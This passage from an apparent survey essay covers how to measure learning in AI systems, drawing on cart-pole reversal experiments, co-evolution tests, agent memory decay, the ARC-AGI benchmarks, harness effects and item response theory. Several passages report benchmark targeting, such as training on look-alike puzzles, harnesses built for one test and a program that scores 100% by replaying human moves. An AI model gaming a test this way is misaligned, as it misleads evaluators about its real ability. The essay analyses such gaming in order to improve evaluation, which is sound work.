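|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

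Training the weights saved only 78 microseconds without the stored solutions but 858 with them. There is therefore no fixed share of the improvement that belongs to the weights. An evaluator who counted only the weights as the learner would treat the stored solutions as part of the test, and her estimate of how much the model learned would depend on whether they were available. (Each figure comes from the best program in a run, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.)

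It seems more sensible to treat the original model, the training method and the rule for reusing solutions together as A, and the changing weights and stored solutions as K. The record of 1,203 microseconds is then a result of the whole procedure. We can infer little from it about the final retrained model, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed only to find one good program, not to remain good at anything else. Asawa and colleagues similarly define the system under test as a model together with its way of learning.

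Whether a tool counts as learning or as equipment depends on where it came from. If an agent writes a program that helps with its next task, it has learned something. If its developer installs the same program, the agent has new equipment, and an evaluator should compare it with other agents that have the same equipment. The evaluator therefore needs a record of where each change came from, as well as the finished system. The distinction stops working for a system that can rewrite everything, including its learning method and its goals, because nothing is then left in A.

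In that case an evaluator can still compare saved copies of one system. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, scores each update against the version from before any updates and counts the cases where performance got worse. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effects of task order from chance variation. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend pausing learning at intervals to test the system, but they doubt that anyone can test a general system thoroughly after every change, especially if it learns separately for each user. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that in March 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor described a process that can update the tool's model weights every five hours. At that rate, a week-long evaluation could span more than thirty versions.

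### Predicting a learner from its design

No accepted theory lets engineers calculate a learner's learning rate, transfer or retention from its architecture, memory and training method, the way they can calculate an aircraft's response to wind. Sheikhlar and colleagues called the workings of autonomous transfer "still an open question" in 2020, and recent results suggest that it remains one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AutoSkill averaged 73.9% on programming, the highest of the eight agents, while the same model without memory averaged 70.2%. On tasks that required using tools over several turns, AutoSkill scored 42.4%, slightly less than the 42.8% the model scored without memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that detailed records help with single-step tasks and more abstract lessons help with longer ones. This is plausible, but it rests on two sets of tasks and one language model.

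*EdgeBench* offers a more mathematical account. It finds that a model's average score after t hours closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the score the curve levels off at, t_mid the time at which it reaches half of that, and β how steeply it rises. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average over the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error of less than one point. They derive its shape by assuming that each part of a task a system has solved helps it with the parts it hasn't. Progress is then slow at first, when it has little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left to gain.

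This forecast is useful, but researchers have to estimate all three numbers from hours of observed behaviour and can't predict them from a model's design. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the close fit is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The curve also describes an average over many tasks, while progress on single tasks often stalls and then jumps. And because the curve tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, it can't show forgetting.

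Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that some learners may be unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly how they work. Tiny differences in experience could grow until two copies of the same learner behave quite differently. A learner could also settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour, and tests might reveal only some of them. A single example would show that a system has one of these problems, but showing that it has neither is much harder. They therefore suggest that developers choose ways of learning that are easier to predict, such as update rules that make small differences shrink, and build in a way to pause learning or undo it.

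## Simulation experiments with changing tasks and opponents

Until learners are easier to predict, researchers have to let them learn and measure what happens. In a simulation, researchers can change one rule of the environment, change it back later, and keep copies of every learner and opponent along the way.

### Reversing a cart's controls

In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues trained five learners on a standard control problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the learner pushes the cart left or right 50 times a second to keep the pole upright. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart gets more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A learner succeeds when it averages 195 steps (just under four seconds) per attempt over 100 attempts in a row.

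The learners first trained with normal controls. The experimenters then reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the cart right, and finally restored them. The second phase shows how well a learner adapts, and the third shows whether it has kept its original skill.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the controls switched as soon as the learner met the success criterion. In the second, the learner also received a signal indicating the current phase. In the third, the controls switched after a fixed number of attempts, whether or not the learner had succeeded.

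The simulations ran on SAGE, the Reykjavik group's Simulator for Autonomy and Generality Evaluation. It can run reinforcement learners and other kinds of learners on the same task, and a tester can vary one property of the task at a time.

Four of the five learners were reinforcement learners. The Q-learner estimates the value of each action in each situation, and the double deep Q-network does the same with neural networks. The policy-gradient learner directly adjusts how likely it is to choose each action, and the actor-critic combines the two approaches. The fifth was a version of NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, whose developers are aiming for general intelligence. The table shows the results under the first condition:

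| Learner | Runs | Form of the sensor readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 30 | 2,592 categories | Succeeded faster in each phase than in the one before |
| Double deep Q-network | 30 | Exact values | Succeeded faster in each phase than in the one before |
| Policy gradient | 30 | Exact values | Slow to retrain compared with its original training |
| Actor-critic | 10 | Exact values | Slow to retrain compared with its original training |
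| NARS | 5 | 256 categories | Similar performance in the first and third phases |

All five learners did far worse immediately after the first reversal. Eberding and colleagues say in their abstract that only NARS performed about as well in the third phase as in the first, and they treat this as evidence of retention. They report in their discussion that the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network got better after every reversal. Both statements could be true, because a learner can lose its old skill completely and still relearn it quickly. But someone who read only the abstract would be unlikely to guess that two of the ordinary reinforcement learners had adapted well.

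It is also unclear how much of the faster relearning came from experience with the pole. Both Q-learning systems started by choosing their actions entirely at random and did so less over time. The experimenters did not reset this exploration rate when they reversed the controls, so a long period of mostly random behaviour lowered the learners' scores in the first phase but not in the later ones. Testing a fresh learner that started with the lower exploration rate would show how much difference this made.

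NARS is even harder to compare with the others. It had a third action, not pushing the cart. It could not handle exact readings, so the researchers sorted each of the four readings into four categories. These were few but well placed, and near upright each angle category covered about 1.1 degrees, compared with 2 degrees for the Q-learner's. One boundary for the cart's speed was at 0.3 metres a second, while the Q-learner's first boundary above zero was at 6.7, so the Q-learner could usually detect only the cart's direction. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that designers put knowledge into a learner when they choose its categories. Since sensors and actuators count as part of the task-environment, NARS was doing a slightly different task.

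They justify running NARS only five times by saying that it behaves deterministically. But they also describe its early exploration as semi-random, and five runs are not many for a system that starts semi-randomly.

The third condition, which used only the actor-critic, shows another problem with the first. The actor-critic had 250 attempts with normal controls, then between 250 and 1,000 with reversed controls, then 250 with normal controls again. The longer it trained with reversed controls, the worse it did when the original ones returned. In the first condition, slow learners spent longer in the second phase because they had to succeed before it ended. Some of the difference between learners in the third phase may therefore come from how long each had practised the opposite skill.

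Some forgetting was unavoidable without a signal. A reinforcement learner of this kind chooses its action from the current readings alone, and the same readings call for opposite actions when the controls are reversed. It can therefore master the second phase only by overwriting what it learned in the first. The signal removes this conflict, and it improved the results of the double deep Q-network, the actor-critic and NARS. The Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner failed to meet the criterion with the signal, perhaps because the researchers had kept settings that suited the original version.

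Eberding and colleagues conclude that a learner should predict what its actions will do, as well as how much reward they will bring. Such a learner could notice a change when the cart moves the wrong way. It could then recognise that only the commands had changed and reuse everything it knew about the pole. At worst it would have to start from scratch, which should take no longer than the first time. They suggest that AERA, another system from their group, could store its old knowledge and reload it when the original controls returned, but they had not yet tested AERA on this task.

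### When opponents improve too

The experimenters decided when the cart's controls would change, but in co-evolution the environment changes because it contains other learners that are changing too. Suppose one population of programs controls pursuers and another controls evaders. In each generation the two populations play against each other, and the most successful programs leave slightly altered copies. A pursuer's fitness is the share of current evaders it catches. Average fitness can stay at 50% for hundreds of generations whether both populations improve at the same rate, neither improves, or both get worse. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who says it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place.

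In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing current individuals against ancestral opponents. The experimenter saves the best individual from every generation and later lets today's pursuers chase the evaders of earlier generations, and today's evaders flee from earlier pursuers. This table gives invented catch rates for three generations:

| | Evader from generation 0 | Evader from generation 100 | Evader from generation 200 |
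|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer from generation 0 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Pursuer from generation 100 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Pursuer from generation 200 | 94% | 80% | 50% |

An ordinary fitness graph shows only the diagonal, which is 50% throughout. In the first column, the evader stays the same and the catch rate rises from 50% to 94%, so the pursuers have improved. In the top row, the pursuer stays the same and the catch rate falls from 50% to 6%, so the evaders have improved too. An experimenter can make such comparisons only between entries that share a row or a column. The same kind of crossed test would separate a year's changes in a learner from those in its environment, and it is easy here because the old opponents are saved on disk.

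The method works less well when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a population plays rock, then discovers paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new strategy beats the one before it, so a test against the latest opponents shows progress at every step, even though the population has returned to its first strategy. A test against all its ancestors would reveal this, because the new rock players beat the scissors players, draw with the old rock players and lose to the paper players. In competitive co-evolution experiments, populations most often cycled in this way, abandoning strategies and rediscovering them later.

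But even with a full set of results against ancestors, the experimenter can't identify the best strategy in a game like rock-paper-scissors, because there isn't one. If she averages the results, the ranking depends on which ancestors she happened to save. Suppose that 60 of 100 saved ancestors play scissors, 20 play rock and 20 play paper, and that a draw counts as half a win. Rock then scores 70%, scissors 50% and paper 30%. Rock comes first only because the population spent a long time playing scissors. With equal numbers of each, all three would score 50%.

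Beating every ancestor would not prove general strength either, since future opponents may play in ways that no ancestor did. Some researchers save a "hall of fame" of past champions and select programs that can beat both those champions and current opponents. This can produce steadier progress, but programs evolved this way have lost to programs evolved without a hall of fame. Their progress was narrow because they had become good at beating one particular history of opponents. Tests that use only the best individual of each generation are also limited, because that individual was the best against the opponents of its own time, and another might have done better against later ones.

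### Language-model agents and hidden rules

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a problem similar to the reversed cart. An agent in a simulated job, for instance in cybersecurity or finance, sees a series of cases and chooses one of four responses to each, ranging from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines which response is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up its own cases and see how well every response would have worked. At some point the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses.

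The scale runs from 0 for random choices to 100 for the best ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Six of the eight clearly did better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by 26.9 points on average in the first batch after it, and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test without a rule change. This raised the average score by 6.2 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.7. GPT-6 Sol hardly improved, which is puzzling because it had also done worse when the rule changed. The researchers suggest that it was already close to the best it could do with a fixed rule, but that doesn't explain why its losses after the change made so little difference to its total.

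The agents recognised new factors more easily than reversed ones. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%. Making them test more cases raised the average number of different cases they tried from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by 2 points. When they could instead keep a full record of the cases they had already answered, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. This suggests they could learn from good evidence but were poor at choosing which evidence to collect.

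The original rule never comes back here, so the benchmark measures adaptation but not retention. Yang and colleagues came closer to the design of the cart experiment. They gave each of their eight agents a test task three times, with five other tasks between one test and the next. Each group of five contained either tasks they expected to help with the test task or tasks they expected to interfere with it.

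All eight agents benefited from the helpful tasks, but the interfering tasks made four of them worse, by as much as 14.7 points, while the other four still improved. Seven agents recovered when helpful tasks followed interfering ones, and five lost part of their gains when the order was reversed. Recent experience thus seems to have mattered more than the whole history. The agents can forget in practice without deleting anything, for instance when they retrieve a newer but less useful record.

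Yang and colleagues then added a filter that decides whether each stored item is relevant to the current task. The filter reduced forgetting for all three agents they tried it on, in both programming and tool use, but it also lowered AutoSkill's average programming score by 2 to 3 points. An evaluator who looked only at forgetting would have missed this drop.

### Memories that get worse with use

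An agent's memory can deteriorate even if its tasks stay the same. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experience into written lessons and keep revising them. They gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model went through these puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle. This control shows that the solutions themselves did no harm.

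A larger test shows why a no-memory control matters too. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of 33 puzzles at least once in ten attempts, but it averaged 58.5% per attempt. After ten rounds of updating its lessons, the average was 38.5%. That is a drop of 20 percentage points from the no-memory average, but it would have looked like more than 60 if the model had been assumed to solve all 33 puzzles reliably without memory.

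Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memories, with full freedom to revise or delete entries. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each solved:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models ended below their best scores, but some decline is likely even if the memory stays equally good, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. It is safer to compare each model's final score with its score without memory. By that measure, accumulated experience hurt GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both ended 10 points lower, and helped Claude Sonnet 5, which ended 8 points higher. GLM 5.2 ended level.

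To find which part of the process caused the damage, the researchers varied what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes. It solved 43.2% of the puzzles when it could rewrite old lessons freely, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% when it only kept the original records. The task and the model stayed fixed and only the learning rule changed, so the differences can be attributed to that rule with some confidence.

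In a sequence of 15 tasks from a text-based science game, an agent that combined its lessons from all the tasks so far finished 203 points behind one that wrote new lessons for each task. Many of the combined lessons had become too general because they no longer included the conditions under which they applied, so an instruction that was correct for one task led to mistakes on another.

Asawa and colleagues likewise found that simple records can beat elaborate memories. Their best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in its context, achieved 25.4% of the improvement available to it. They divided each system's gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older experience can help. Plasticity is the gain on later problems, after the system has received some feedback. GPT-5.4 with its full history had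 one of the higher total gains, at 20.1%, but almost no stability, and nearly all its improvement came from repeated practice between changes.

Many experiments on language-model agents lack the controls needed to support such conclusions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from their context while conditions change, notes that many papers do not report how an agent performs without memory. Without that comparison, an agent's success may come from following instructions well or from finding an almost identical earlier case. The survey lists other useful controls, including an agent that is told the current rule and one that is given misleading old memories. If an agent fails even when told the new rule, it has trouble applying the rule, and detecting changes better would not help.

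### Choosing which changes to simulate

Experimenters can make a fresh copy of a program, but not of a person. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models get better at an obscure board game with practice. A model plays the game ten times while taking notes, and its score is the better of its last two results. A fresh copy plays only twice, and the difference between the two scores measures what the model gained from the extra practice. In July 2026, this difference was about zero or negative. By October, it was 5 of the game's 21 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and 2 to 3 for other leading models. For human players, Epoch AI had to compare each person's last two games with their first two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the first games would not count.

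The same benchmark shows that a simulation still depends on its designers' decisions. GPT-6 Astra found a way to use one card to avoid much of the planning that the game normally requires, and its score rose sharply. Epoch AI banned the card and checked that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models' scores. The simulator made this easy to test. But the best human player had also used the card. Finding a powerful legal move is arguably a good example of learning, and further simulation could not settle whether the benchmark should reward it.

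A result may also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that changing a game's layout or characters can slow an agent's learning even when the rules stay the same. Two simulations with the same rules could therefore give different estimates of how quickly an agent learns. An office or factory differs from any simulation in far more than its layout.

Simulations are most convincing when they show that something can happen, or what caused it in a particular case. The experimenters changed only how long the actor-critic trained with reversed controls, so the longer training caused its worse later performance. Simulations cannot show how often a deployed system will face a change like this, because the researchers choose the changes. Wang and colleagues tested only one kind of rule change, in which the general form of the rule stayed the same. The sequences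 that Asawa and colleagues used are also short, with tens of problems, whereas a company might use an agent for months. A memory that still helps after forty problems could do harm after four hundred.

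## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI series

The tests with the reversed cart and the shifting rules measured how learners cope when a familiar problem changes. The ARC-AGI series uses problems that its designers hope the learners have never seen. François Chollet published the first set in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more. AI systems now score highly on all three, partly because developers have been able to target the tests.

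### The first two sets

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as counting and the persistence of objects, which children acquire by about the age of four. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

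Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and it reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on the public puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but more complicated rules. An average puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, up from 30. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%.

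### What the models had absorbed

The designers kept the test puzzles secret so that no developer could train a model on the answers, but a model can still practise on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. A developer has a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of these puzzles, a hidden test puzzle will probably resemble one the model has already practised.

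Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that something like this has happened, based on evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions did not name the test or mention any colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for these numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen the format in training, but Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot measure the effect of this or tell whether developers caused it deliberately.

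Two models with the same score may therefore have had to learn very different amounts during the test. CompressARC, a tiny network, is at one extreme. It starts from random numbers for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, so any prior information about grids comes from its designers. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Testers tell a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit its moves. The model has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help.

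Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player should have learned on earlier ones, so they test transfer within a game. A player who gets through the first level by luck will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs put together. This is the sort of comparison between tasks that Thórisson and colleagues wanted, but it catches little more than duplicates. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games has 200 lines. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it needs at least 200 lines, which is already half of 400. Only a pair that the same 200 lines can solve would fail the check. If the two solutions had 150 lines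 in common, a joint program might have 250 lines, and the games would count as distinct. (The check is stricter if the separate programs are longer than they need to be.)

The division into 25 public games and 110 hidden ones protects better against practice. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so a developer who generates thousands of imitations of the public games gains less than one who did the same with the earlier puzzles.

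The designers had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level. When they say that humans can solve 100% of the games, they mean that every game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

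### Scoring by the number of moves

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline is h actions and the system took a, it earns

(h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. When it is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

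Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three of five levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. If the score were just the share of levels completed, it would be 80%.

This scoring penalises systems that try everything until something works. It measures how much experience with the game a system needed, as Chollet's definition requires, and does not count computation between moves. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run when the system takes more than five times the human median number of moves on a level. The designers consider the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would score less than 4%. But a system has to complete the levels in order, so one that is stopped on level 2 cannot attempt the later ones. The limit could therefore hide a learner that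 starts slowly and then improves.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no higher. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for, or mistook a new game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout.

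They also sometimes won a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. But the second level required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus kept clicking on the targets until the run failed. Someone who saw only the first level would have concluded that Opus had learned the game.

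By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With OpenAI's memory management and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because an AI might need much more exploration even in games it could solve. But leading models that work out a game's rules generally play about as efficiently as people.

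The latest results have the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's memory management and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% in the same two setups. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

### What the harness removes

OpenAI had looked into the effect of the harness in July, when Sol's low score puzzled it. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

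ARC Prize then tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the other. One likely reason is that a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to reach them again on every move. It is less clear why low effort did worse than no effort.

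Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with OpenAI's memory management and no reasoning effort beat Astra at full effort on the standard harness by 34 points. But the title overstates the case, because the model made a large difference too. Sol had much the same help from OpenAI in July and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Constantin is right to object to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, in which both the model and the harness changed. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

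Astra's stored reasoning about a game is part of what it has learned, so it belongs to the controller. The standard harness deletes this reasoning after each move, except for what Astra writes in its notes. The lower score therefore measures how Astra performs with part of its memory removed. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats all providers alike, and that a future general system should be able to manage with its own notes. Treating providers alike makes the harness useful for comparing models under one set of conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and the higher one is more relevant to a customer who wants to know how well Astra learns in OpenAI's products.

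### What a harness can add

A harness can also contain knowledge that the model never acquired. The Decoder reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI, said testers may use general settings available to every customer but not software made for the benchmark.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness, software made for the benchmark, that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The paper concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The example supports this only in part, because the harness helped with one of the two games that its builders had not worked with.

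Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With their weights unchanged, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. Opus played first, Fable replayed every game on which Opus had scored below 80, and the higher score counted. ARC Prize does not accept results on public games as evidence of general ability. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

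It is often hard to tell how much of the learning a system did itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system never trains its weights on the test games. During a game, it learns only through its context and its files, where it records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system works out what to write in these files, but its builder designed it to keep them.

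Astra needed less guidance. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate programs for each game, including one to find routes through a maze and another to predict where patrolling guards would go. These programs count as learning, but the ability to run code was a tool that the human testers did not have.

### Using one rule in several ways

A system that gives the right answer to a puzzle may still have only a partial grasp of the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went back to 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and tested each rule in five further ways. After seeing the usual examples, a model had to:

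- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- find a starting grid that the rule would turn into a given result.

These tests resemble Bieger and Thórisson's four tests of understanding. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles. Each model's score fell by 25 to 52 percentage points.

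Some of this fall is simple arithmetic, since a model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only 59% of the time. Chance also affects which puzzles a model solves. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both.

The models also often contradicted a rule that they had correctly written as a program. Every test began with an empty context, so a model that had found the right rule for the first test had to find it again for the second, much as Sol had to work out its game again on every turn. The contradictions therefore show that the models did not infer the rule reliably, but not that a model would misapply a rule it still had in memory.

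Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, and on these the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The low scores may mean that earlier practice had helped with the public puzzles. But the researchers think the new puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, which could also explain the low scores. For each new puzzle, they checked only that at least one of two or three team members could produce the correct grid, so it is hard to say how many people would pass all five tests. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort and are older than Astra, which might do much better.

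### Replacing a beaten test

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

A sceptic might reply that the designers change the standard once a model meets it. They define general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. They built a test of that efficiency, and a model beat the human baseline within six months. They are now discussing tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. If every success leads to a harder test, no result could count as reaching the goal.

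The designers' answer is that the goal hasn't changed. In December 2024, Chollet proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and each new test is another attempt to find such tasks. There is also a practical reason to replace a test when the best systems all score close to 100%, because it can't show which of them is better.

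This answer works only as long as the new tests are easy for people. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require systems to create new ideas. Unless the designers find a kind of invention that is easy for people, many ordinary people will fail too. An AI system's failure would then be weak evidence that it can't learn what ordinary people can, and the sceptic would have a much stronger case.

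Chollet's standard also makes launch scores easy to misread. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so a launch score near zero partly reflects how they chose the tasks. It doesn't measure how far AI is from human ability in general. The score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% by September on the same harness, but this gain can't be added to the earlier one on ARC-AGI-2, because a percentage point on one test has no fixed equivalent on the other.

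## Statistical models that estimate difficulty and ability separately

Schools have a similar problem with exams, because this year's pupils may get better marks than last year's either because they know more or because the exam was easier. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, handles this with item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability separately from the difficulty of each item (a question or problem). *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) recommends psychometrics to AI researchers because benchmarks of specific tasks give no scientific basis for predicting performance on unforeseen ones.

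### The Rasch model

The simplest version comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the test-taker's ability θ minus the item's difficulty d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding on an item of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1, 27% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 3.

Adding 100 to every number changes the system's ability from 1 to 101 and the difficulties from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 100, 101, 102 and 103. The differences between ability and difficulty stay the same, so the predictions do too, and no amount of test data could show which set of numbers is right. This does no harm when one group takes one test, because the evaluator can set the average difficulty to zero and measure everything from there. But if a second group takes a second test, its results have their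 own arbitrary zero, and the evaluator can't tell how the two scales line up.

Under the Rasch formula, the two learners who each scored 60% in their own year's environment both have an ability 0.41 units above that environment's difficulty. These scores would result if the new learner were five units better than the old one and its environment five units harder, or if the learners were equally good and the environments equally hard.

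To connect the two scales, the evaluator needs an anchor, something that stays the same across both tests. Suppose she runs the old learner in the new environment and it scores 40%. Its ability is 0.41 below the new environment's difficulty, so the new environment is 0.81 harder than the old one and the new learner is 0.81 better than the old one. The formula also predicts that the new learner would score 77% in the old environment, the one combination she hasn't tested.

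This prediction assumes that a single number describes each learner. If the new learner has forgotten the old environment and scores only 40% there, the formula still predicts 77%, because the other three scores are the same.

### When the anchors move

Item drift is a change in an item's difficulty relative to other items. With AI systems, an obvious cause is that developers train later systems on published questions.

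Suppose an evaluator uses old questions of difficulty 2 as anchors, and a new system answers 73% of them correctly. She concludes that its ability is 3. But if the questions have leaked and are now as easy for this system as questions of difficulty 0, its ability is only 1. She will then assign a difficulty of 3, instead of 1, to new questions that the system gets right half the time, and these questions will inflate the scores of later systems.

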